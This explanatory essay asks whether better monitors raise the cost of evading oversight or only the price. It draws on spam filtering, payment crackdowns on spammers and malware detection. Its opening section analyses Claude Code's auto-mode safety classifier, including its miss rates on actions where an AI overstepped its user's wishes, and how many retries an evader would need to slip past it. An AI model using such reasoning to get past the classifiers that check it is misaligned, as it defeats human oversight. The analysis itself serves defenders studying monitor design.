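# Do more capable monitors make oversight harder to evade, or only more expensive to evade?

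## What would count as a change in the cost of evasion?

A monitor is a person or automated system that inspects behaviour or content and flags apparent rule violations. Examples include spam filters, antivirus programs, classifiers that look for forbidden posts on social media, and AI models that check another model's work before anyone acts on it. An evader, such as a spammer, a malicious user or an AI agent, tries to break the rules without being flagged. Defenders regularly replace their monitors with more capable ones, and evaders adapt.

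Suppose a company runs a monitor that an evader can get past for $100, then installs a better one that raises the price to $1,000. Whether oversight has become harder to evade, or only more expensive to evade, depends on more than the tenfold increase. It also depends on how many innocent people the new monitor stops, how the price changes when the company spends more again, and whether the evader pays the $1,000 once or every time.

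Rises of this size do occur. Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool, used to ask its user to approve each risky command, but in August 2026 Anthropic made an automatic classifier the default reviewer for most individual and team plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which 1,053 paid testers worked through a coding session where one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. If an evader could retry without limit or penalty, and each try had the same independent chance of success, the average number of tries per success would rise nearly eightfold, from about 1.2 to about 9. Claude Code does restrict retries, returning to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. The user, who is the weaker reviewer, then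 decides, but by that point has some reason to pay attention.

### False alarms and the flagging threshold

Most monitors in effect give each case a score and flag the cases above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more evaders but also flags more innocent cases, and a monitor that flags everything is useless even though it catches every evader. A monitor's false positive rate is the share of innocent cases it flags.

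Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives figures for this trade-off in a two-stage classifier. A fast filter, instructed to err on the side of blocking, flags actions, and a slower stage reasons through the flagged ones. The filter alone blocked 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of a set of real actions in which the AI had overstepped what its user wanted. With both stages running, the classifier blocked only 0.4% of the ordinary actions but missed 17% of the bad ones. The set contained only 52 bad actions, and the two settings differ in more than a threshold because the second stage also reasons for longer. By the same free-retry arithmetic, an evader would need about 15 tries per success against the filter alone and about 6 against both stages. Dropping the second stage would therefore more than double the number of tries an evader needs, but it would also raise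 the number of needless interruptions for users from 40 to 850 per 10,000 ordinary actions.

A fair comparison of two monitors therefore holds the false positive rate fixed and measures how much each one catches. The tester study counted only dangerous commands, so its two catch rates do not show how much of the classifier's lead comes from better judgement and how much from blocking more readily. Other figures point to better judgement. Users in ordinary work refuse about 3% of all prompts, rightly or wrongly, while the classifier blocked 0.4% of innocent actions. But these figures come from different samples, and the 0.4% comes from an earlier version of the classifier.

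### The cost curve

Evasion cost (E) is the least an evader must spend, in money, compute, time or skilled work, to succeed with a stated probability. The idea has a history in spam research, where *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010) credits Lowd and Meek (2005) with the concept of a classifier's "minimal adversarial cost". This is the distance between the message a spammer would most like to send and the closest message the filter would let through, with each edit weighted by how much it hurts the spammer. The paper gives a link to the spammer's shop a larger weight than an ordinary word because removing the link hurts more than changing the word.

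That definition measures one fixed filter. To ask what better monitors buy, E has to become a function of D, the defender's spending. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, set this up for wars and cyberattacks: fix the level of success the attacker wants, fix what the defender spends, and find the smallest attacking investment that gets there. Plotting the result against D gives the cost curve. The simplest curve for present purposes is

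E = a·D^e

where a and e are fixed numbers. A larger a multiplies evasion cost by the same factor at every level of spending, which is a level shift. The exponent e is the slope, the percentage by which E rises for each one per cent rise in D. If D doubles, E rises 1.41 times at e = 0.5, exactly 2 times at e = 1, and 2.83 times at e = 1.5.

If the company in the opening example was spending $10,000 and had a slope of 0.5, three quite different new monitors would produce the same tenfold rise at that budget.

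| Monitor | Cost curve | Evasion cost at D = $10,000 | Evasion cost at D = $1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | D^0.5 | $100 | $1,000 |
| New, level shift only | 10·D^0.5 | $1,000 | $10,000 |
| New, slope of 1 | 0.1·D | $1,000 | $100,000 |
| New, slope of 1.5 | 0.001·D^1.5 | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |

An evader facing a $1,000 cost cannot tell which new monitor is in place, and neither can the company until it spends more. A level shift does make evasion more expensive, but the effect wears off if both budgets keep growing. If the company's budget grows a hundredfold and the evader's grows by the same factor, from $100 to $10,000, the evader can again afford to get past the monitor with the level shift. With a slope of 1, the cost of evasion grows in proportion to the company's budget. With a slope above 1, it grows faster, and the evader falls steadily behind.

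Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, drew this kind of curve with computation in place of money. One axis carries the compute a defender spends on adversarial training, that is, on training a model with attacks against it so that it resists them. The other carries the compute an attacker needs for a 2% success rate. Both axes are logarithmic, which turns the formula into a straight line whose steepness is e. On a line of slope 1, both sides can double their compute and the success rate stays at 2%. (The slopes they measured for individual models were below 1.)

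People often describe the balance between attack and defence as a single ratio, such as $3 of attack for every $1 of defence. Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that this assumes the ratio holds at every scale, so that $6 million of attack offsets $2 million of defence. Anyone who quotes such a ratio without naming a budget has assumed that e = 1 in the formula.

The slope can also change as the defender's effort increases. In another of Garfinkel and Dafoe's models, attacker and defender both search a piece of software for unknown flaws, each finding them at random, and the attacker can use only the flaws that the defender missed. If there are ten flaws and each unit of effort finds one, an attacker who wants one usable flaw on average needs 10/(10 − D) units of effort, where D is the defender's effort. The attacker needs 1.25 units when D is 2, 2 units when D is 5, and 5 units when D is 8. The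 slope at those points is 0.25, 1 and 4. When D is more than 9, even an attacker who finds all ten flaws expects less than one usable flaw, so no amount of effort is enough. A researcher who had measured only low values of D would have concluded that defence was not worth the effort.

The slope can also go the other way. In the model of *The Adversarial Discount* (2026), which concerns AI in cybersecurity, an attacker earns part of its return by degrading defences already in place. A larger defence gives the attacker more to degrade, and a defender who starts with the advantage can lose it by growing. The two models disagree because they make different assumptions about what the attacker does with a larger defence, and neither paper could settle that from theory alone. A measured slope applies to the range of spending in which it was measured, and extending it beyond that range is a guess.

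### Changes in kind

If the cost of evasion follows a power curve in the defender's spending, D, it grows by the same factor each time D doubles, and an evader with a large enough budget can still succeed, however steep the curve. A change in kind means that the cost grows faster than any fixed power of D, that no budget is enough, or that evasion requires something the evader cannot buy at scale.

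The standard example of work that grows faster than any power comes from cryptography. A sender can attach to each message a tag computed with a secret key, and a forger without the key may have to search for it. Under the *security strength* entry from NIST, the US standards agency, a system has N bits of strength if breaking it takes about 2^N operations, so each extra bit doubles the forger's work. If the forger can only find the key by trying every possibility, lengthening it from 80 to 128 bits, a factor of 1.6, makes the search about 280 trillion times as long. A power curve would need an e of about 71 to match that step, and above 110 to match the next step of the same proportion. Even with exponential growth, an attack can still be feasible at the key length a defender uses, and NIST no longer considers 80 bits secure enough.

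*Secure Communications Over Insecure Channels* (Merkle, 1978) describes a scheme whose slope is steep but falls short of this. It lets two strangers agree on a secret key while an enemy listens to everything they send. One of them makes N puzzles, each of which takes about N steps to solve and hides a different key. The other picks a puzzle at random, solves it, and announces only the identifying number inside. Both now know which key to use. The enemy has to solve puzzles until the right one turns up, which takes about N²/2 steps on average. If N is a million, each stranger does on the order of a million steps and the enemy does about 500 billion. The slope is 2, and Merkle was clear that an exponential method would be better.

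Barak and Mahmoody-Ghidary (2009), in *Merkle Puzzles are Optimal*, later proved that if a scheme's only tool is an idealised random function, the attacker's work can grow no faster than the square of the honest users' work. They also gave reasons not to judge a scheme only by whether that growth is a power or an exponential. A large enough power could be secure in practice, and it becomes more useful as computers get faster and honest users can run more steps. The schemes in common use that are thought to do better than any power, such as Diffie–Hellman and RSA, rest on conjecture, and someone might yet find an attack that exploits their algebraic structure. A defender may therefore be better off with a proven power than with a larger advantage that is only conjectured.

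Cryptographers have long studied defences that no budget can defeat. In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*, Shannon (1949) separated how secure a cipher is against an enemy with unlimited time and manpower from how much labour it takes to break. He showed that perfect secrecy is possible, meaning that an enemy who intercepts a message learns nothing about its contents. Few people use it because it requires as many possible keys as there are possible messages. Similarly, *Protecting Communications Against Forgery* (2003) uses a counting argument, with no assumption about how hard any computation is, to prove that an attack on its scheme succeeds with probability below 2^-108. Because that chance is not zero, a forger who accepts those odds can simply guess, so the definition of evasion cost needs a stated probability of success.

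For monitors that judge content, a claim that no evasion exists usually depends on what the evader is assumed to be able to do. In *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection*, Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues (2026) searched for the lowest-cost set of changes that would make a detector accept a fraudulent website, and recorded an infinite cost where no set within the budget worked. In their stricter setting, with detectors that relied on features such as a site's age and traffic, 17 to 19% of the fraudulent sites could not evade some of the models. Much of this result came from the researchers' own rule that a site could not acquire a fully legitimate record of age or traffic. For the sites that could still evade detection, the median cost was the same as in the less strict setting.

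Their reason for the ruling illustrates an obstacle that money does not easily remove. A phisher can change a page's links or get a free security certificate in less than a day, but needs weeks or months to establish a long-standing domain, steady traffic and a good reputation. According to figures that Allagan and colleagues cite, half of phishing campaigns last less than 21 hours and 95% end within 72, so most are over before a new domain could age enough. A larger budget can't speed up that aging, but it might buy a domain that is already old. If enough people sell aged domains, phishers can pay instead of waiting, and the apparent change in kind becomes a level shift.

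### Finding a method and using it

The cost of evasion includes a discovery cost, paid once to find a working method, and a per-use cost, paid each time the method is used. If a method costs $10,000 to find and $1 to use, someone who uses it once pays $10,001, while someone who uses it 10,000 times pays $20,000, or $2 per use. If the finder publishes the method, everyone else pays only $1 per use.

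The defender can partly control the number of uses. If the company notices the method and blocks it after 100 uses, the average cost rises to $101, even though the method was no harder to find and no more expensive to use. A monitor could therefore improve a good deal in practice without changing the result of a test that measures only the cost of a first success.

The 11% miss rate in the Claude Code figures might mean that every dangerous command has an 11% chance of getting through on every try, in which case the evader always needs about nine tries per success. Or the classifier might pass the same one command in nine every time. Then the evader needs about nine tries to find such a command and one try per success after that, so the eightfold rise was almost entirely a rise in discovery cost. Published figures often cover only one of these two costs. Allagan and colleagues, for instance,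 count the cost of making the right changes to a website, and they note that a real attacker with few chances to test might never find out which changes those are.

Evaders also differ in what they can pay, so a higher price can deter some of them without a change in kind. An evader who gains $500 from each success will stop when the price rises from $100 to $1,000, and it hardly matters to the defender whether a level shift or a steeper slope raised it. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) models a profit-seeking attacker who invests nothing once a system's vulnerability falls below a certain point. In one of its examples, the prize is $100,000 and each attempt costs $10,000, so an attempt with less than a one-in-ten chance of success loses money on average.

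A higher cost does not deter an evader who will pay whatever it takes. Such an evader pays $1,000 as readily as $100, and is stopped only if evasion is impossible, costs more than everything it has, or requires something scarce that it cannot buy. It may also need to succeed only once. A spammer sending 10,000 messages cares whether each one costs $2 or $101, but the per-use cost is irrelevant to a saboteur who needs a single success and can afford the $10,001.

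## What did better spam filters do to spammers?

Spam is unsolicited email sent in bulk, mostly to sell something. By about 2012 spammers were sending some 100 billion messages a day, and email providers blocked the great majority before anyone saw them. *The Economics of Spam* (Reiley and Rao, 2012) estimates that spam costs American firms and consumers about $20 billion a year, and that society loses $100 for every $1 of profit a spammer makes. If the two figures cover roughly the same costs, spammers were making only around $200 million a year.

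### How the trade adapted

Each improvement in filtering made spammers change how they worked. When mail servers began to refuse mail from addresses on shared blacklists, spammers began sending from botnets, which are networks of other people's computers infected with malicious software. When filters began to analyze the text of messages, spammers wrote software that made every message different. *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) describes both moves and concludes that the contest changed how spammers operate but did not change the spam problem much. Filtering also led spammers to send more, since fewer of their messages got through.

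*The Economics of Spam*, a Conversable Economist blog post by an editor of the journal that published Reiley and Rao's paper, quotes their account of other rounds in the contest between spammers and email providers. Providers let users vote on whether a message was spam, and spammers voted too. In four months of 2009, 63% of the "not spam" votes at Yahoo came from users who had never voted "spam".

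Providers also tried to stop spammers from opening free accounts in bulk by asking each new user to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle of distorted text meant to be readable by people but not by software. Spammers first tried recognition software, and providers made the puzzles harder until many honest users struggled with them. Spammers then hired people to solve them. Even as the puzzles became harder, the advertised price of having workers solve a thousand fell from nearly $10 in 2007 to $1 in 2009, because the work moved to countries with lower wages. If each account sent only 100 messages before the provider closed it, solving the puzzles would have added about $100 to the cost of sending a million messages at the 2007 price and $10 at the 2009 price.

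These changes also split spamming into separate trades. *Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, 2011) reports that a decade earlier one spammer might have handled everything from sending the mail to customer service. By the time of the study, botnet owners rented out their networks, resellers supplied web addresses, and online shops handled payment and delivery. The spammer had become an advertiser who earned a commission of 30 to 50% on each sale. Such specialisation spreads the discovery cost. Someone who could never have built a botnet could rent one, and its builder could recover the expense from many customers.

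### What one campaign earned

To find out what spam earned, Kanich and colleagues infiltrated Storm, a large botnet, in March and April 2008. They ran eight of the machines that relayed orders from Storm's operators to the computers that sent the spam. In those orders, they replaced links to Storm's online pharmacy with links to a harmless copy they had built. This let them count how many people responded to spam that the botnet would have sent anyway. The copy worked like a real shop until visitors clicked the checkout button, which returned an error message. The researchers counted everyone who got that far as a buyer, although some might not have completed a real purchase.

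Over 26 days the orders covered 347,590,389 pharmacy messages. Mail servers accepted about 82.7 million of them. The shop received 10,522 visits and 28 attempted purchases, worth $2,731.88 in all.

The campaign therefore brought in $7.86 per million messages. The shop would have kept about half of that, leaving the spammer roughly $3.93. Anecdotal reports put the price of hiring someone to send spam at just under $80 per million messages, about twenty times as much. At an average sale of $98, a spammer who paid that price and kept half of each sale would have needed about 1.6 sales per million messages to break even, but Storm got only one per 12.4 million.

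Storm kept sending pharmacy spam anyway, so it presumably made money. Kanich and colleagues suggest that the botnet's owners ran the campaign themselves and paid little beyond the wages of two or three good programmers. They estimate that they saw 1.5% of the network, which would put the whole campaign's revenue at about $3.5 million a year if it ran continuously at the same rate. They call that assumption dangerous with so few sales, and they warn against applying the rate to other campaigns. If their explanation is right, only people who already owned a botnet could make money this way, and even their margin may have been thin enough for a new defence to matter.

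The study also allows a rough estimate of how much filters had raised the cost of reaching a reader. The researchers added test accounts to Storm's mailing lists. At Gmail, 0.00683% of the pharmacy messages sent to those accounts reached the inbox, or about one in 14,600. At $80 per million sent, each message in a Gmail inbox cost about $1.17, compared with less than a hundredth of a cent without a filter. Their department's filtering appliance, on slightly lenient settings, let through 0.131%, or about six cents per delivered message. These figures come from one campaign over a few weeks and can't be used to rank the products, but the increase is large enough to take seriously.

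Spam survived a cost increase of more than ten-thousandfold largely because many people did not have filters as good as Gmail's. If every provider had filtered as well as Gmail, only about 24,000 of the 348 million messages would have reached an inbox, too few to plausibly produce 10,522 visits. Some visitors may have clicked on messages in their junk folders, but most must have had weaker filters. Kanich and colleagues found many smaller mail domains that seemed to have no effective protection. Spammers pay for every message they send and earn from the people who see them, so spam could stay profitable even when a few large providers had excellent filters.

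### Why a better filter can mean more spam

Reshef and Solan (2005), in *The Effect of Filters on Spam Mail*, had already modelled a population divided in this way. Some users have a good filter that lets through a share r of spam, and the rest have an older one that lets through a larger share q. A small fraction s of users are potential buyers. Each of them spends T dollars on a spam-advertised product at most once a year, and ignores any given message with probability p. Sending a message costs d dollars, and spammers send every user the same number of messages, z, each year.

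A potential buyer with the good filter sees r·z messages, so the chance that he or she buys something during the year is

1 − p^(r·z)

and for one with the older filter it is 1 − p^(q·z). Both chances climb quickly at first and then level off, because a person who has already bought is worthless to the next spammer. The spammers divide the sales in proportion to the messages they send, and each goes on sending until one more message would bring in no more than it costs.

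The very first message is worth about

g = T · s · (−ln p) · (the average share that filters let through)

since it has to get past a filter, reach a potential buyer and persuade that person. If g is below d, nobody can profit and there is no spam. If g is above d, the market settles at a single value of z, however the spammers divide it among themselves. Reshef and Solan then prove that raising d always lowers z. Improving the good filter always reduces r·z, the number of messages its owners see. But it can move z itself in either direction.

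That ambiguity arises because a better filter makes a spammer's next message less likely to arrive, but also makes a reader who does receive it less likely to have already spent the year's money on other spam offers. When spam is cheap and plentiful, the second effect can be larger.

In an example with invented numbers, there is one spammer, half of all users have the good filter, and the older filter lets through half of all spam. One user in 1,000 is a potential buyer, who has $100 to spend and responds to one in 1,000 of the messages they see. Solving Reshef and Solan's equation gives these yearly figures per user.

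| Good filter lets through | Cost per million messages | Messages sent | Seen with good filter | Seen with older filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $2 | 8,900 | 1,800 | 4,400 |
| 10% | $2 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| 5% | $2 | 8,500 | 420 | 4,200 |
| 1% | $2 | 5,600 | 56 | 2,800 |
| 20% | $4 | 6,200 | 1,200 | 3,100 |

In this example, when the better filter improves from letting through 20% of spam to 10%, the spammer sends about 13% more, and people with the older filter see about 600 more messages a year. When it improves to 1%, the spammer gains little from writing to people who have it, and everyone gets less spam than at the start. Doubling the cost of sending helps both groups straight away.

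The most important assumption is that people buy only once a year. In the proof, a better filter backfires only if a potential buyer with the good filter sees more persuasive messages in a year than there are spammers. A message counts as persuasive if it would have produced a sale had the person not already bought. With one spammer the threshold is one, and the example starts at 1.8. With 40 spammers, a person who buys once would have to see more than 40 persuasive messages in a year. That is hard to believe of a trade with many competing sellers, but easier to believe if a few botnets dominate. Reiley and Rao report that global spam fell by a third when Microsoft and others took down a single botnet, Rustock, in March 2011.

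Two more assumptions have the same effect. Spammers in the model cannot skip people with good filters, although some real spammers target particular groups. The filters also do not learn, whereas a real spammer who sends more is easier to identify, which Reshef and Solan admit might reduce the total amount of spam. Reshef also worked for Blue Security, an anti-spam company, so he had a stake in the debate over remedies. The result on sending costs is more robust because it holds throughout the model, while better filters backfire only under special conditions.

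The same worry can arise even if people buy more than once. *Toward an Information-Compatible Anti-Spam Strategy*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, treats readers' attention as a common resource, like a fishery, that each spammer uses up, leaving less for the others. Filters clear the inbox, so any message that gets through has less competition and earns more. New spammers then enter until the extra profit is gone. According to the article, spammers can also learn for free which of their messages a public filter blocks, a problem that the theory of querying a filter makes precise.

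As evidence, the article cites the growth of spam, which had doubled according to a December 2006 headline. Spam volume did grow while filters improved, but botnets were also making messages cheaper to send. Under either model, that alone would increase spam, so the growth does not show that better filters caused it.

### Cutting off the money

If spammers respond to costs, a defender might do better to attack whatever they find hardest to replace. Levchenko and colleagues looked for that weak point by tracing the path from a spam message to a delivered product. Between August and October 2010 they collected nearly a billion web links from spam, identified the sales organisations behind the shops being advertised, and bought goods from those shops with specially issued Visa cards. The card records showed which bank took the payment for each shop.

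Most of what a spammer needed was cheap. A web address cost under $1 in bulk, and virtual hosting with a company that ignored complaints cost $30 a month. Bank accounts that could accept card payments were much scarcer. Only 13 banks handled the 76 purchases for which the researchers had records, and three banks handled payments for over 95% of the goods advertised, weighted by the volume of spam. Opening a new account took days or weeks, and the researchers found no intermediary that would provide one in less than five days.

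Within a year, some of the companies whose products the shops were copying had begun to act on this weakness. They made test purchases, identified the account behind each shop, and complained to the card networks, which could fine the bank. In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) followed 40 sales organisations over about two years, 25 selling pharmaceuticals and 15 selling counterfeit software. They attempted 676 purchases, completed 429, and obtained the dates of many of the complaints. In all but a handful of cases, the account disappeared within 30 days of a complaint.

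The researchers looked at accounts that had gone out of use and checked what happened to their next purchase from the same seller. The outcome depended on the trade.

| | Accounts | Seller used a new bank | No further purchase succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmaceuticals, no complaint | 141 | 47% | 18% |
| Pharmaceuticals, complaint | 32 | 78% | 13% |
| Software, no complaint | 44 | 41% | 18% |
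| Software, complaint | 16 | 50% | 38% |

Complaints against pharmacies made them change banks but, at least in this small sample, did not make purchases fail permanently any more often. For software, the failure rate doubled, though this was based on only 16 accounts. Other evidence makes the software result more convincing. One large manufacturer pursued every seller it could find and complained about each new account as it opened. In late November 2011, one sales organisation told its advertisers that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing while it looked for another. Soon afterwards, a Russian-language forum participant wrote that all the software programmes had closed. At least two, however, had stopped selling the complaining company's products and kept their banks.

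The costs favoured the defender. A test purchase cost a few tens of dollars. A seller who lost an account could also lose the money the bank was holding back against refunds, in many cases more than $1 million, and miss sales while it searched for a replacement.

Sellers tried to protect their accounts by screening out test buyers, but they blocked genuine customers too. One pharmacy organisation began demanding photo identification from new customers in January 2012, and an advertiser working for it said that only about 10% of his orders were now going through. Another pharmacy affiliate complained that Visa "is burning us with napalm". Some organisations instead hid what they were selling from the banks. In 2010 close to 90% of pharmaceutical transactions carried the correct category code, but by the last two months of the study about 70% carried a false one. Accounts opened on false pretences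 were less likely to last, because many banks closed them as soon as they found out.

The payment campaign left counterfeit software sellers short of something they could not simply buy more of, a bank willing to keep them as customers. Filters had not done this in a decade, and it comes close to a change in kind. The effect on pharmaceutical sellers looks more like a higher cost of doing business, since most found another bank. The observations end in mid-2012, too early to tell whether the software trade recovered.

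Reshef and Solan's model helps explain why payments were a good target. Losing a bank account lowers T, the money a spammer can collect from a buyer. Their equation depends only on the ratio of d, the sending cost, to T, so halving T has the same effect on the amount of spam as doubling d. Cutting off payments also protects people with poor filters, because a message that cannot produce a payment is not worth sending to anyone.

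### When a language model writes the message

In 2008, Storm's software was already filling templates with words from lists, so that each message came out different at almost no cost. Language models can also write a fresh message for every recipient, but this challenge to filters that look for repeated text is not new. Language models could, however, make the text more natural, more persuasive or better fitted to the reader.

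Storm's figures give an estimate of how many sales a spammer would need to cover the cost of having a language model write each message. Providers charge by the token, a fragment of a word. At a hypothetical price of $0.40 per million tokens, writing a million 200-token messages would cost about $80, the same as sending them cost in 2008. A spammer who paid for both would need 3.3 sales per million messages to break even, twice as many as one who paid only for sending and about 40 times what Storm achieved. Storm's entire revenue would have covered the writing only at a price below four cents per million tokens. Reusing each text thousands of times would reduce the cost, but filters could then recognise the repeated text again.

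If each successful fraud brings in $5,000, rather than the $49 that a spammer might keep from a sale of pills, one success in 31 million messages covers the cost of writing and sending them. The price of text would then hardly matter to a fraudster, and even a small gain in persuasiveness would be worth paying for.

Better writing would do little to get spam past blacklists, which act on the sender's address. In the Storm study, 81% of the machines that reported on their deliveries appeared on a single blacklist at some point. When a machine was listed after the researchers first saw it receive orders, the listing typically came within an hour and a half. The payment defence works less well against phishing, because a phisher who steals passwords does not need a merchant account, while a pill seller needs a bank that will accept card payments.

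## Why did some malware detectors cost attackers more than others?

The payment campaign hurt spammers because a bank account was much harder to replace than a web address. People who build detectors for malware (software written to do harm) face a similar choice of target. They can examine a file's exact contents, fragments of its code, or what the program does when it runs. An attacker escapes by changing whatever the detector examines, so evasion takes more work when that is harder to change.

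### Four kinds of detector

The simplest detector keeps a list of fingerprints of known malicious files. A fingerprint, or hash, is a short code computed from the whole file. Two different files almost never share one, so false alarms are very rare, but an attacker can give a file a new fingerprint with almost no effort by changing a single bit. According to *Trident* (Saul, Chia and colleagues, 2026), Microsoft reported blocking 4.5 million new malware files a day in 2025.

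Other detectors search for a signature, a short sequence of bytes peculiar to a piece of malware, and block any file that contains it. Small changes elsewhere in the file no longer help, so the attacker has to alter or disguise the bytes that match. Saul and colleagues still consider signatures easy to evade, and the defender often has to pay an analyst to write each new one.

A behavioural detector runs the program in a sandbox, an isolated test machine, and records which files it creates or deletes, which settings it changes and which other programs it starts. Disguising the code doesn't change what the program does, so the attacker needs either another way of doing the harm, which takes skilled work, or a program that does nothing suspicious during the test. Saul and colleagues found that most of the malware their behavioural rules missed had left a nearly empty record. Some programs had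 crashed, and others had probably recognised the sandbox. Testing also takes the defender longer, since a single file can take five minutes or more.

Machine-learning classifiers use thousands of labelled examples to learn what separates malicious files from innocent ones. Researchers had tried this on Windows programs by 2001. Most of these classifiers rely on static features, which software can read without running the file, such as its size, the text inside it and the system functions it calls. They can recognise new malware that resembles old malware without anyone having to write a signature. But an attacker can change many static features without changing what the program does, and may even do so by accident in a routine update. A newer and more accurate detector can therefore be easier to evade than an older one that monitors behaviour.

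### Ranking what defenders detect

In March 2013 the security blogger David Bianco ranked the things a defender can detect by how much losing them hurts an attacker. He called the ranking the Pyramid of Pain and expanded on it a week later in *What Do You Get When You Cross a Pyramid With A Chain?* (2013). The pyramid covers whole attacks on an organisation's network, of which malware is only one part. The levels, from bottom to top, are as follows.

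| What the defender detects and blocks | What the attacker has to do next |
|---|---|
| File fingerprint | Change any part of the file |
| Internet address | Switch to another, often for free |
| Domain name | Register another and wait up to a day or two |
| Distinctive traces on the network or a computer | Work out what gave the tool away and fix it |
| Tool | Find or build another and learn to use it |
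| Tactics, techniques and procedures | Learn a new way of working, or give up |

Bianco thought that almost everyone was focusing on the wrong end of the pyramid. A security company had just published a detailed report on a hacking group, and he saw a lot of discussion of its long list of domain names but little of its data on how the group's 40 or more tools behaved. He also argued that defenders get more for their effort at the top of the pyramid, because learning to detect a technique takes a lot of work at first but each further detection takes little more, while the attacker has to develop a new technique every time.

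Bianco did not measure any of these costs. The argument also assumes that attackers develop their own techniques. If they can buy or rent a technique from whoever invented it, as spammers rented botnets, the cost is much lower.

*Summiting the Pyramid* (Adams, Daszczyszak and Luke, 2024) describes how MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, turned the pyramid into a method for scoring individual detection rules, first released in 2023. The method, from MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, places everything a rule checks on a grid. The five rows run from values an attacker can change at will, such as a file name, up to behaviour that no version of a technique can avoid. The three columns show how deep in the operating system the evidence originates: in an application (A), in the part of the system where ordinary programs run (U), or in its core (K). Evidence from deeper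 down is harder to bypass.

The Center's worked example is a rule for detecting AdFind, a tool that intruders use to look up accounts and computers on a company's network. The rule raises an alarm when a program with AdFind's file name is started with certain AdFind commands. The commands belong in row 2 because changing them requires altering the tool's source code, while the file name belongs in row 1 because anyone can rename a file. Since the rule requires both, an attacker has to change only the easier one, the file name, so the rule scores 1U. The Center then replaces the file name with the original name recorded inside the program when it was built. Changing that name requires rebuilding or editing the program, so the rule's score rises to 2U.

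That improvement required changing one field in the rule. But the scale only ranks rules, so the step from 1 to 2 could represent ten minutes of an attacker's time or ten days. The Center warns that higher-scoring rules are harder to build, but it leaves out the resources needed to write and run them. The scores therefore can't show how much an attacker's effort rises as the defender's does.

A high score for one rule can also be misleading if the attacker has another route. *Beyond the Heatmap* (Feffer, 2026) describes a newer MITRE tool that takes the known ways of carrying out a technique and counts how many a set of rules can detect. If there are eight ways and the rules cover two, the attacker can use any of the other six, so the difficulty of evasion depends on the easiest of those. The theory of evasion makes this calculation exact. The tool also scores precision, or how well a signal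 separates attacks from ordinary activity. An attacker may be unable to avoid some action, but detecting it is little help if innocent users also perform it all day.

### Accuracy and robustness

These rankings rest on expert judgement. *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2017) tested whether what a detector examines matters more than how accurate it is. The paper compared four machine-learned detectors of malicious PDFs. Two, SL2013 and its successor Hidost, examine how the objects inside a PDF are connected. The other two are versions of PDFRate, which examines a document's content and details such as its size and author. One version measures the amount of each feature, and the other records only whether the feature is present.

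On ordinary test files, all four detectors rated a random malicious file as more suspicious than a random innocent one over 99.9% of the time. The researchers then ran an automated attack that generated altered versions of 100 malicious files and checked in a sandbox that they still did their harm. The attack failed on 16% of the files against SL2013 and on 2% against each of Hidost and the PDFRate version that used amounts. It failed on all 100 against the PDFRate version that recorded only presence or absence.

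The two PDFRate versions used the same 135 features and were about equally accurate on ordinary files, so their accuracy did not predict the difference in how hard they were to evade. The researchers call the result a great surprise and do not explain it. One possible reason is that adding more of something a file already contains changes a feature that records the amount, but not one that records only whether it is present.

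They also looked for conserved features, which an attacker cannot change individually without breaking the malware. They found 8 among SL2013's 6,087 features, 7 among Hidost's 961 and 4 among the 135 in the yes-or-no PDFRate. A standard statistical method for choosing SL2013's eight most useful features picked only three of the conserved ones. Such methods select the features that best separate malicious from benign files in existing data, and those differences may only reflect the attackers' laziness. For example, malicious PDFs often lack an author's name, but adding one is easy.

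The researchers then retrained the detectors in three ways. The first used successful examples of the attack. The second, which was simpler, simulated an attacker who changes features directly, without checking that a working file could have them. The third used the same simulation but did not let the attacker change the conserved features. The table shows the share of the 100 files on which the original attack failed.

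| Detector | Original | Trained on the attack | Trained on simulated changes | Simulated changes, conserved features fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16% | 96% | 62% | 87% |
| Hidost | 2% | 98% | 70% | 100% |
| PDFRate, amounts | 2% | 96% | 100% | not applicable |
| PDFRate, yes or no | 100% | not needed | 100% | 100% |

Training on the attack itself mostly protected against that one attack, even though it looks best for SL2013. When Tong and colleagues tried a different attack on the three detectors with yes-or-no features, the versions trained on the first attack stopped none of the files in most cases, while the versions trained with the conserved features fixed stopped all of them. A detector that withstands only one method may add very little to the effort of evasion, since attackers can switch to another.

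A detector that used only SL2013's eight conserved features also withstood the first attack completely, but it missed 11% of ordinary malware even when set to flag 4% of innocent files. The malware needs these features to work, but innocent files can have them too. The detector also has to read the features correctly. An attack that exploited a flaw in how PDFRate's software read files defeated its conserved-features-only version every time, while the version that used all the features and had trained with the conserved ones fixed still stopped it 98% of the time.

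In this experiment, the features a detector examined clearly mattered more than its accuracy on ordinary files. Training also mattered, since SL2013 went from 16% to 96% with the same features. All of these figures are success rates for attacks of limited effort, and the researchers did not measure how much effort evasion required. When they gave the first attack more rounds against the version of SL2013 that had trained on it, the attack gained very little.

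### How detectors age

Malware also changes when no one is trying to evade a particular detector, and a detector that relies on easily changed features should go out of date faster. Researchers long missed this because they mixed old and new files before splitting them into training and test sets, so a detector could learn from malware newer than some of its test files.

*TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) measured how much worse malware detectors do on apps newer than their training data, using 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, a tenth of them malware. It scored detectors by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of malware a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. Two well-known detectors scored 0.91 and 0.83 when the training and test apps came from the same mix of years. When trained on 2014 apps and tested on apps from the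 next two years, they scored 0.58 and 0.32. The second detector's score fell more, although its original publication had reported the higher score, up to 0.99.

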